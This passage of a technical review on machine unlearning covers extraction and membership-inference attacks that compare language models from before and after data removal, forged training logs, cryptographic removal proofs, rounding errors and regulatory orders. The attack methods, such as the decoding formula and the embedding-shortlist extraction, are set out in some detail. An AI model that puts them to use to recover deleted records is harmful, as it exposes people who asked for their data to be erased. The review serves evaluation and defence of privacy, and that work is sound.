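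The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B on a full dataset, then started again from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuned on the data without a random tenth. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted passage, or the question in TOFU's case, and tries to generate the rest. At each token, the attack computes

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new),

with w = 2 for Phi and 1.4 for Llama, and picks the token with the highest q. It ignores tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely. The formula resembles Divergence Decoding, but it strengthens the influence of the deleted data.

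Suppose the next word in a deleted medical record is "psoriasis". The old model gives "eczema" 40% and "psoriasis" 30%, while the new model gives them 40% and 5%. The old model alone would output "eczema". With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.4 for "eczema" and 1.8 for "psoriasis", so the attack recovers the deleted word.

The table shows the share of deleted passages whose whole continuation the attacker recovered. The bio texts are biology papers distributed with WMDP.

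| Dataset | Base model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Bio texts | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Bio texts | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On a set of synthetic patient records, using both models instead of the old model alone raised the rate from 14% to 21%. This advantage was smaller when the old model had trained for longer and already recited more by itself. An attacker might also get part of the advantage by comparing the old model with the public pretrained one, so the gains may overstate how much the deletion itself revealed.

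Approximate methods can leak even more to someone who has the weights from before and after removal. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the beginning of the text. It shortlists tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) changed during removal, then builds sentences from them, favoring fluent ones that are much more likely under the old model than the new one. For Llama2-13B on TOFU, it recovered 92% to 96% of the removed texts in full, depending on which of six removal methods was used. Retraining would probably change nearly every embedding, making the shortlist much less useful.

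### Membership inference from both models

Revealing that a record was deleted can be harmful even if its contents stay hidden, for instance when the records belong to patients with a particular disease. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that comparing the models from before and after a deletion can reveal it. They trained many pairs of classifiers on their own data, with and without a chosen record, and used the outputs to train an attack that recognises deletions. They then tested the attack on other classifiers that had been fully retrained after a deletion.

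On a decision tree that predicts people's income, the attack had an AUC of 0.88, while ordinary membership inference on the original model alone was no better than guessing (0.50). On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the AUC was only 0.51, so not every model leaks this way. The attack was also weaker against SISA, probably because averaging several models reduces the effect of any one record. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that comparing the models from before and after removal can also expose records that remain in the training data.

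### Why these attacks don't refute exact removal

Suppose a company publishes its total payroll, which is £520,000 before an employee leaves and £470,000 afterwards. The second figure is exactly what it would have been if that person had never worked there. Anyone who has both figures can still subtract one from the other and learn that the employee's salary was £50,000.

Exact removal likewise doesn't guarantee anything about the old model, which still contains the influence of the deleted records. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues recovered at most 1.3% of the passages when they used only the new model, which was itself the retraining reference. People whose data a company has deleted may expect protection against attacks that also use the old model, but a proof about the new model can't provide it.

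### Reducing the leak, and what it costs

A company that offers its model only through an interface can withdraw the old version and delete its saved copies. It then can't return to that version if the new one is faulty, and auditors can't compare the two. Withdrawal also doesn't affect outputs already saved or weights already downloaded.

Deleting records in batches makes each one harder to identify. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, deleting 0.2% of the records together, instead of one at a time, reduced the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842. Batching also saves computation, but people have to wait longer for their data to be removed. It may not prevent attackers from extracting the deleted text, since Wu and colleagues found that the size of the forget set had little effect on extraction.

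Even adding ten times as much unrelated data as deleted data during retraining reduced extraction only slightly, and it more than doubled the computation. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better, but enough noise to bring extraction close to the level possible with the old model alone left the new model barely more useful than the original pretrained one.

Adding noise to the new model can't hide what the old one leaks, so protection has to start with the original training run. If that run is (ε, δ)-private for a record, and the company then retrains without the record using fresh random choices, the same ε and δ apply to both models together. This assumes that the deletion request didn't depend on the old model. When Chen and colleagues trained both versions of a classifier with differential privacy at ε = 4.64, the attack's AUC fell from about 0.97 to 0.52. Publishing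 only the predicted label, without probabilities, reduced the AUC to about 0.55, but other researchers have shown how to estimate the probabilities by querying a model many times.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares how several defences affect accuracy, including on Pythia-70M, a small language model adapted to classify text. All of them reduced accuracy. Differential privacy reduced it the most, and returning only the predicted label reduced it the least.

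### Detecting that a model has undergone removal

An attacker without the old model may still be able to tell that the new one has undergone unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original language models from versions treated with the unlearning methods RMU or NPO. They report over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and stronger traces in larger models. Their poster shows that unlearning is easier to detect from a model's internal activations than from its text.

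This comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't directly measure how far the treated model is from a retrained one. A retrained model would also differ from the original, but it would have no trace of a removal step. Training the classifier to tell treated models from retrained ones would be a better test of removal.

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker can identify the items a developer deliberately removed, even when the model no longer reveals anything about them. A list of these items could expose sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies. Suppressing the items as strongly as RULE does may make them easier to spot.

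## Evidence that the removal was carried out

Comparing a model with retrained ones requires the training data and enough computing power to train more models. A person who asked a company to delete their records usually has neither. They can question the chatbot, but an output filter or a model altered to hide the records could produce the same answers as real removal. The company also has an incentive to skip removal, which takes computation and can make the model worse.

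A court or regulator might obtain more than a user can, such as the weights or a log of the training run.

### The same weights can come from different data

An expert can't tell from a model's weights whether the company trained on a particular record, because training on different records can produce the same weights (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*).

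Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y as wx. For a loss of ½(wx − y)², the gradient from one record is (wx − y)x. In this example, w is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Batch | Records (x, y) | Gradient from each record | Average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | −2 and −4 | −3 | 1.3 |
| B | (3, 4) and (1, 4) | −3 and −3 | −3 | 1.3 |

The batches have no record in common, but both move the weight from 1 to 1.3.

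A training log doesn't prove the removal either. It lists the model's checkpoints and the batch used at each step, and an inspector can rerun any step to check that the batch leads from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the company trained on batch A, which contains the record (1, 3), and the record's owner asks for its deletion. The company can leave the model unchanged and write batch B, which lacks the record, in the log. Rerunning the step with batch B gives the same checkpoint as batch A, 1.3, so the forged log passes inspection.

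Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove removal by showing that training without the record could have produced the same weights. The only useful claim a company can offer for inspection is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outsiders to check. This agrees with the definition of exact removal, which applies to a procedure rather than to one set of weights. The company picked batch B because it reproduces a gradient that the deleted record helped to create, so the record still influences the model. In an honest rerun, the company would choose batches without regard to that record.

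### How hard forging is in practice

The example has only one weight to match. For a network with a million weights, the forged batch has to match a million numbers at once.

Large batches make forging easier, because averaging over many records brings the updates from different batches closer together. Let σ² be the variance of the update from one record, summed over all the weights. The probability that the average update from b random records is at least a distance r from the overall mean is at most σ²/(br²). With σ² = 1 and batches of 1,000, two random batches give updates within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time. For this bound to guarantee the same probability at a distance of two millionths, the batches would need ten trillion records each. In principle, a company that can choose any batch size and collect unlimited data can forge to any tolerance above zero.

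Thudi and colleagues tried this forgery on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. For a step that had used the deleted record, they drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose result was closest to the real checkpoint. With batches of 1,000, the forged result was about 10⁻⁶ away. Trying each batch takes one gradient computation, and the dataset of 60,000 digits makes only 60 such batches. A forger who tries more than 60 candidates for each forged step therefore does more computation than honest retraining would take. On a much larger dataset, forging a few steps would take far less computation than retraining.

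Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small enough depends on how closely an honest rerun matches. Because rounding differs between hardware, an inspector may have to tolerate some noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise on several kinds of network, including transformers, and compared it with the errors left by existing forging attacks. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who sets the tolerance at the noise level can detect such forgeries.

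If the inspector has the original hardware and software, the tolerance can be zero, as in bit-for-bit replay of a recorded run. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods can't reach zero error, though a different method might. There can be infinitely many batches with exactly the right gradient, but most contain impossible records, such as pictures with negative brightness. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, suitable records occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs and random sampling is very unlikely to find one, but it doesn't rule out that a more systematic search could.

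A company could make forging much harder by publishing a fingerprint of its training log before anyone asks for a deletion. If the rules require a replay that keeps the logged order and blanks out only the deleted records, the company cannot substitute other batches.

### Cryptographic proofs of removal

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that lets users check a removal without seeing the model or anyone else's data. The company publishes hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so publishing a hash commits the company to the data behind it. The company then uses SNARKs, a kind of cryptographic proof, to show that a program ran correctly on the committed data.

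1. **Agree on the programs.** The company and its users settle how to initialise the model, train it and remove records from it, including the random seeds.
2. **Commit to the data.** The company gives every record a unique identifier and publishes hashes of the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records, which is empty at first.
3. **Prove the training.** It publishes a proof that the agreed program, run on the committed records, produced the committed model.
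4. **Prove the update.** When someone requests a deletion, the company runs the removal program and moves the record from the training list to the deleted list. It publishes new hashes and a proof that it did both correctly.
5. **Exclude the record.** The user receives a short proof that the record is on the deleted list. Every later update needs a proof that this list has lost nothing and that no record is on both lists.

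The company would have to break the hash function or the proof system to add the same record back without detection. It also can't forge batches freely, because the agreed program determines how to use the records. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a later proof system, adds defences against two known forging attacks. One attack samples many batches and keeps the best, and the other replaces each deleted record with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

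Eisenhofer and colleagues timed the protocol on a linear regression model with 100 training records of ten numbers each. Proving the original training took about four and a half minutes. They then deleted ten records in three different ways.

| Removal program | What it does | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains again without the deleted records | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
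| Amnesiac unlearning | Subtracts the updates computed on the deleted records | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Optimisation-based | Trains the model to increase its loss on the deleted records | 53 s | 20 s |

The two faster programs only approximate removal. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, does not undo the effect that deleted records had on later updates. The cryptographic proof shows that the company ran the agreed program, and it would be just as valid for a program that left the weights unchanged. Somebody has to show separately that the program removes the records' influence, as the proof for SISA does.

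The largest model tested was a neural network with one hidden layer of four neurons and about 50 weights in total. Proving its training on 100 records took 24 minutes and 16 seconds, or roughly half a minute per weight. In these tests, the size of the computation to be proved grew almost in proportion to the number of weights. At the same rate, a model with a billion weights would take more than 900 years for the same 100 records. Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't try to optimise the proof system, and they expect advances in cryptography to make the protocol faster.

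Secure hardware is an alternative to the slow proofs. A protected area of a processor runs the training and signs the result with a signature that users can check. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a system by Weng and colleagues that runs SISA this way. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and such hardware has had problems with limited memory and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

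### What a cryptographic proof leaves open

The proof covers only the series of models whose hashes the company published. The company could keep an undisclosed copy of the old model and use it to answer questions. Other cryptographic methods can prove that an answer came from a particular committed model, but they don't show that the old copy is gone. Eisenhofer and colleagues call secure erasure a difficult problem in itself.

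A company could also add the deleted text back under a different user's identifier, which the protocol would treat as a new record. A public log of added data could reveal the match, but not whether the company had cheated or another user had honestly contributed the same text. Such matches would be common in web text, where many documents have copies.

As with SISA, proofs that begin with fine-tuning cover none of the pretraining data.

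Users have to keep checking later updates, or trust an auditor to do it for them. Otherwise they wouldn't notice if the company stopped supplying valid proofs.

### Guarantees that rounding can break

Even when a company honestly runs the right program, the model it releases may not have the guarantee that researchers proved for it, because proofs about removal usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* that a cryptographic proof doesn't solve this, since it can confirm that an update ran and still not show how much rounding error has built up. They mention ZK-APEX, a 2026 system for zero-knowledge proofs of approximate, personalised unlearning, among the work their method could complement.

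Rounding can cause errors when deleting a record, for example from a least-squares model with one weight. The weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², so deleting a record only requires subtracting its terms from the two sums. Suppose the computer keeps four significant digits, the retained records are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the record to delete is (100, 100).

| | Sum of x² | Sum of xy | Weight |
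|---|---|---|---|
| All records, exact | 10,014 | 10,028 | 1.001 |
| All records, as stored | 10,010 | 10,030 | 1.002 |
| After deletion, as stored | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Retrained on the retained records | 14 | 28 | 2 |

The removal leaves a weight of 3, but retraining would give 2. If an engineer checks the weight of 3 against the stored sums, the error appears to be zero, because 3 × 10 is exactly 30.

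Zhao and colleagues' method, Executable Release Certification (ExecCert), checks the actual numbers that a company is about to release. If the removal method comes with its own certificate, ExecCert can test whether the rounded model still meets it. It can also bound the distance to the retrained model without retraining. Write H and B for the exact sums of x² and xy over the retained records, w for the computed weight, and P for an approximation of 1/H. If |1 − PH| is at most a, with a below 1, and |P(B − Hw)| is at most b, then w is at most

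b / (1 − a)

away from the retrained weight. In the example, P = 1/10 gives a = 0.4 and b = 1.4, so the error is at most 2.3. The real error is 1.

A long-running service doesn't have the exact sums, so ExecCert tracks an upper limit on how far the stored sums could have drifted from them and adds that to the bound. It releases the model only if the total is within a tolerance set in advance. For certificates based on noise, the company must also allow for rounding. If exact arithmetic puts two models within 0.00005 of each other and rounding can add another 0.00005, the usual formula requires twice as much noise.

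Zhao and colleagues tested long series of deletions on simple classifiers attached to frozen image and text models. The classifiers used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the tolerance was a relative error of 0.1%. Of 9,000 models computed from sums stored in 32-bit numbers, 7,293 met the tolerance. All of these passed a check against the stored sums, but so did 1,703 models that were too far from retraining. ExecCert approved none of the models that missed the tolerance. Its incremental version, which updates its evidence after every deletion, approved only 4,838 of those that met it at the first attempt. A version that rebuilds its evidence for each check approved 99.97% of them. With sums stored in 64-bit numbers, all 9,000 models met the tolerance and ExecCert approved every one.

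The number format of the weights can make the required tolerance impossible to meet. For one classifier, no set of weights in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, could meet it, though weights in FP16, which divides its 16 bits differently, could.

ExecCert also changed some results for published removal methods. With one method based on Newton steps, the service should have retrained up to four requests earlier than it did. Another method, for graph neural networks, produced models with a median error of 8.9%, while Zhao and colleagues' target was 0.1%. This doesn't refute that method's own certificate, which relies on added noise and doesn't guarantee meeting that target.

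In the test closest to a language model, Zhao and colleagues froze the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained a ridge classifier with 3,073 weights to judge the safety of answers. The incremental version certified all 21 test cases, taken from series of 1,000 deletions, in about a second each. But the guarantee covers only those 3,073 weights, not the frozen model. The incremental version also stores several tables with an entry for each pair of weights, which would be impossible for the whole language model. The alternative for other classifiers requires a convex loss.

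ExecCert is a check for the company's own engineers. It assumes they honestly report which records they kept and which program they ran, so an outsider would still need one of the methods above to verify their report.

### Training a measurable gap into the model

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a type of evidence that works with large language models. The company compares the original model with the treated one on answers from the forget set. For each token in an answer, it calculates

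gap = log(probability under the original model) − log(probability under the treated model)

and averages the result over the answer. If the original model gives a token 50% and the treated one gives it 1%, the gap for that token is about 3.9. The audit score is the AUC for telling forgotten answers from retained ones by their average gap, so a score of 1 means perfect separation.

Several common removal methods already score close to 1. For those that don't, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage called GapWiden. It penalises the model whenever the average gap on a forgotten answer is below 6, and whenever the probabilities of retained answers change. A gap of 6 means the typical token has become about 400 times less likely. On TOFU with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, GapWiden raised the audit score for gradient ascent from 0.62 to 1.00 when the forget set was a tenth of the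 data.

This large gap makes the forgotten material easier for outsiders to recognise. In a test where an attacker tried to tell answers about forgotten data from ordinary ones, GapWiden raised the attacker's advantage over chance for gradient ascent from 0.10 to 0.30, out of a maximum of 0.5.

The second stage, GapVeil, hides this by having the original model write the answers. The program measures the gap for each draft. If the gap is too large, it rejects the draft and has the original model write another with the rejected draft's content words blocked. This reduced the attacker's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every removal method. It worked less well on MUSE's news articles, where the forget and retain sets share many names and topics. The filter blocked correct answers about retained articles, and the average score on retained material fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

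After a person's data has supposedly been removed, a model trained on that data still generates every reply. The filter uses the treated model only as a detector. This may keep the data out of the replies, but by the definitions used here it is suppression rather than removal.

The gap isn't evidence of removal either. GapWiden trains the model to increase the same number that the audit measures, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Yang and Yeung's model with altered logits would also pass, even though it still contains all the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Its gap is about 7.7 for a token that the original model gave 90% probability.

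A perfectly retrained model could fail the audit because the gap between its loss and the original model's may be too small. Yang and Yeung's retrained TOFU models had a loss of at most about 2 nats on the forgotten answers, so their gap was at most about 2 nats. If the retain set contains many near-copies of a record, retraining might produce almost no gap. A better audit would compare the gap with the one that retraining produces, but that again requires a retrained model.

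A user also has to trust the company's score, because calculating it requires both models. Giving an outside auditor access to them creates another risk. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains the weights might be able to use the gap to extract the data that people asked to have deleted.

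## Evidence at the scale of production models

Proofs of exact removal hold for models of any size, but only if the model is trained the way the proof describes. Most researchers have done this only with small models, or only for data added in fine-tuning.

### The largest test of each method

The table lists the largest model on which each method's developers tested it.

| Method | Largest model | Data the guarantee or test covers | Deletions | Kind of guarantee |
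|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 2.8 billion parameters | Pretraining, 33.6 billion tokens | One set of passages | Exact |
| SISA with adapters | 110 million (BERT-base) | Fine-tuning, 48,000 examples | 16 in a batch | Exact |
| S3T | 13 billion | Fine-tuning, Alpaca instructions | None at this size | Exact, but for only part of the retain set |
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | Added experts, 50 billion tokens each | Whole datasets | Exact with an untuned router |
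| SIFT-Masks | 700 million | Fine-tuning, 2,500 users' comments | 500 users in turn | Exact |
| Minimum rule | Two models of 350 million | Pretraining, a web dataset | None | Limit on copying, not removal |
| Replay | 2.8 billion | Further training, 20,256 passages | 1,013 records at once | Identical to a specified rerun |
| Private training (VaultGemma) | 1 billion | All pretraining data | None needed | Certificate, ε ≤ 2 per 1,024 tokens |
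| Noise added in blocks | 11 million (ResNet-18) | All training, CIFAR-10 pictures | One class at a time | Conditional certificate, ε = 165,000 |
| ExecCert | 3,073 weights on a frozen Llama | The added classifier only | 1,000 in turn | Limit on distance from retraining |
| NULLs | 1 billion | Pretraining, 32 billion tokens | Chosen articles | None, only a comparison with retraining |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Pretraining, chosen topics | Whole topics | None, only a comparison with filtered training |
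| Divergence Decoding | 8 billion | Fine-tuning, 4,000 questions | One forget set | None, only a comparison with retraining |

Plain retraining is the only method in the table that exactly removes pretraining data from a whole model with billions of parameters, and it saves no computation. FlexOlmo is the closest to production size, but its guarantee does not cover the trillion tokens used to train its public model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, *Hubble*, 2025), nearly 450 times as many as in the largest retraining test.

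SISA's proof would still hold for a model with a trillion parameters, so the open questions are how well the ensemble would perform and how much it would cost. The evidence for NULLs, by contrast, depends on where training stores facts, which could change with model size.

### How size, data and repetition affect memorisation

Hubble is a family of open models that Wei and colleagues pretrained in pairs. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on nearly the same text plus planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The main models had one or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

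The researchers planted each text a random number of times, from zero to 256. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched planted texts, so they would know the true number of copies. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

With the same number of copies, larger models memorised more. Models of the same size memorised less when trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The next table shows how well membership inference worked on the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset. Each figure is the AUC of the best of four simple tests, so 0.5 is chance.

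| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Much like the attack on Hayes and colleagues' largest model, these tests can barely detect a text that appears once. For passages, a standard power calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting the group at the 5% significance level requires about 500 planted texts and 500 comparison texts. A single person's deletion request will rarely involve that many texts.

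Memorisation also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. A one-billion-parameter model showed no memorisation of them by the end if they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout. This is a drawback for replay, which takes the least computation when the records that people might withdraw come last. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorisation, so the early texts may still have had some influence.

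When biographies appeared many times in the training data, an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract more from the eight-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions than from the one trained on exact copies.

Wei and colleagues also tried three approximate removal methods, including RMU, on the eight-billion-parameter model with the larger dataset. They tried to remove half of the passages and biographies that had 256 copies each, while keeping the other half. A successful method would reduce knowledge of the first half to the level of the model without planted texts and leave everything else unchanged. None of the three did this, and all of them also damaged knowledge of the half that was meant to be kept, so they seem to have weakened the model's knowledge of that kind of text in general.

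The model without planted texts isn't quite the right reference for this test, because its training data also lacked the half to be kept. As on TOFU, training on the retained half might make some of the deleted details easier to guess.

Production models are far outside the range of these experiments. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the size of Hubble's larger dataset. If only relative frequency mattered, a text would need 480 copies in a dataset that size to be as exposed as a text with 16 copies in Hubble. But the largest production models also have many more than eight billion parameters, which increases memorisation. Two model sizes and two datasets aren't enough to predict the combined effect of more data and more parameters. Hubble also has only one run for each main combination, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

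### What regulators have asked for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) helps national authorities apply the GDPR consistently. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an authority that finds unlawful training can order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

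The opinion also lists optional safeguards, including output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Its remedies include data deletion, model deletion and filtering, but not a certificate of removal.

A company can also show that its model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or not, is insignificant. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model. This standard differs from matching a model retrained without the data, because an anonymous model could still have a skill that it learned from someone's data.

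In draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) wrote that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques. When sensitive data that a company scraped by accident shows up in a model's answers, the EDPB says the company should take immediate measures, such as strengthening output filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. It suggests that unlearning might replace filters or retraining in the future, if it can then guarantee deletion.

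France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, says in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that a company that still has the training data should consider retraining whenever this would not be disproportionate. The company may handle several requests in one retraining run. According to the news site PPC Land, the final version of the guidance requires robust output filters or similar measures when retraining is disproportionate.

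Lawyers disagree about whether a person can insist on retraining. Juliussen and colleagues, cited in *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), argue that the GDPR gives people this right because no other method has a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, since SISA also has a proof, but SISA doesn't help a company that has already trained an ordinary model. The CNIL, by contrast, accepts that the high cost of retraining can justify refusing a request. Grasshoff and colleagues also warn of a loophole that lets a company refuse if it shows that it cannot identify the person within its model, which is usually true of a neural network.

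### Orders to delete models, and copyright cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models. The law firm Mintz traces this remedy to a 2019 case in which the FTC told Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the photo app Everalbum gave the company 90 days to delete every model it had developed even partly from its users' biometric data. Mintz (2024) also quotes a proposed settlement that required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete customers' photos and videos and any models derived from them.

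In these cases, companies had to delete both the data and the models. Deleting a model removes the data's influence without requiring a mathematical proof, as long as no copy of the model, or other model derived from it, survives. Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, as evidence of deletion.

Such orders may become rarer. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote a commissioner who said in March 2026 that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". In April, Clarifai said it had deleted three million photos that came from the dating site OkCupid, along with the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid but had not accused Clarifai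 of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models.

The largest copyright settlement so far required only data deletion. In July 2026, a US judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and copyright owners, the National Law Review reports. Anthropic must destroy the books it downloaded from two pirate libraries and any copies, except where it is legally required to preserve evidence. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of its commercially released language models. If so, those models contain nothing from the pirated files to remove. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed.

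The Munich ruling on song lyrics could eventually require more than an output filter. As Meese explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court found two acts of copying, one in the model and one in its answers. A filter would deal only with the copying in the answers. The court granted an injunction, ordered disclosure and left damages for later, according to the blog TechnoLlama.

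None of these orders, settlements and statements involved a certified removal.

### Synthetic data, later training stages and descendants

Experiments on removal usually start with one dataset and one model, but production models also depend on earlier models. Suppose a company trained a model on someone's blog, then used that model to write exercises for training a new one. The blog isn't in the new model's dataset, so retraining the new model without it changes nothing. To remove the blog's influence completely, the company would have to retrain the old model without the blog, generate the exercises again, and retrain the new model on them.

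Synthetic text from one older model can also carry a record's influence into every SISA shard, as distillation between shards does.

Companies also train a model in several stages. After pretraining, they typically fine-tune it on instructions and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it generated itself. To remove a pretraining record exactly, a company has to repeat every later stage from the new weights. It can't reuse the logged answers from reinforcement learning, because the record influenced the model that generated them, so the retrained model has to generate new ones.

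Other companies may then fine-tune, merge or distil the finished model. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derived versions "models in the dark", because companies in the supply chain typically know only their immediate neighbours. The GDPR obliges a company to tell recipients of personal data about a deletion unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but a developer whose weights anyone can download doesn't know every recipient. Some models never have a final version, because their developers keep updating them with new data. Each update inherits the influence of all the earlier ones, so a deletion from one version affects every version that follows.

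Data may also survive outside the model's weights. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey of unlearning for language models that search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents can hold the deleted information. A system that uses these stores can reproduce the information even after it has been perfectly removed from the model.

Deletion requests also keep arriving. The EDPB describes erasure as one of the most used GDPR rights. Companies normally have a month to respond, and the CNIL accepts a two-month extension for a complicated retraining. If retraining takes one month, a company that batches its requests would have to start a new run at least every two months, since a request that arrives just after one run starts has to wait for the next.

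### A programme of tests

The following programme combines tests from the research on removal and is not an established protocol. It compares a removal method with retraining at several model sizes, under conditions closer to production.

A laboratory would plant invented records in the pretraining data of models with, for example, one, three and eight billion parameters, and vary the number of copies of each record, as in Hubble. Some records would contain facts, and others would teach a made-up skill, such as solving problems in an invented notation. After training, the laboratory would choose at random which records to delete, so that nobody could tailor the method to them.

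Each treated model must be compared with retrained models, which take a lot of compute to produce. Training all the Hubble models took about 200,000 GPU hours. If training time is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens took roughly 1,600 of those hours, and an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion took roughly 60,000. Nineteen retrainings, enough to rank one treated model at the 5% level, would take about 30,000 GPU hours at the smaller size and 1.2 million at the larger. Doing all 19 only for the small model, with three retrainings and three removals at each larger size, would take less compute.

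The laboratory would then ask the models questions in new wordings and languages, and test the made-up skill on new problems. For the relearning test, it would fine-tune treated and retrained models on some of the deleted facts and test them on other deleted facts, as Deeb and Roger did with treated models.

A separate run would process 1,000 deletion requests one at a time, including some from people who chose their requests after querying the model. After 10, 100 and 1,000 requests, the laboratory would compare the model with a retrained one. Finally, it would put treated and retrained models through the same instruction tuning, distillation and 4-bit compression, then repeat the earlier tests.

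| Test | Result that would count against the method | What can't be extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Planted records at several sizes | The gap from retraining exceeds a limit set in advance, or grows with model size | Results for much larger models, or for natural text with unknown copies |
| Repeated matched retrainings | The treated model knows more, or less, about the deleted records than all 19 retrained ones | A small ε, or the amount of retraining noise at other sizes |
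| New wordings and skills | The treated model keeps a fact or skill that retrained models lack, or loses one they have | Skills that the model learned from many sources at once |
| Relearning | The treated model recovers untaught facts faster than retrained models do | Attacks with other data, settings or more computation |
| 1,000 deletions in turn | The gap grows, deleted facts return, or the total work exceeds that of periodic retraining | Longer series, or requests with a different pattern |
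| Later training and compression | A gap appears that was not there before | Other training data or future compression methods |

A bad result for SISA, replay or another method with a proof would point to a bug or a broken assumption, such as a shard containing text generated by a model trained on another shard. It would not refute the theorem. For methods without a proof, these comparisons are the main evidence, so a method that fails at three billion parameters should not be trusted at three hundred billion.
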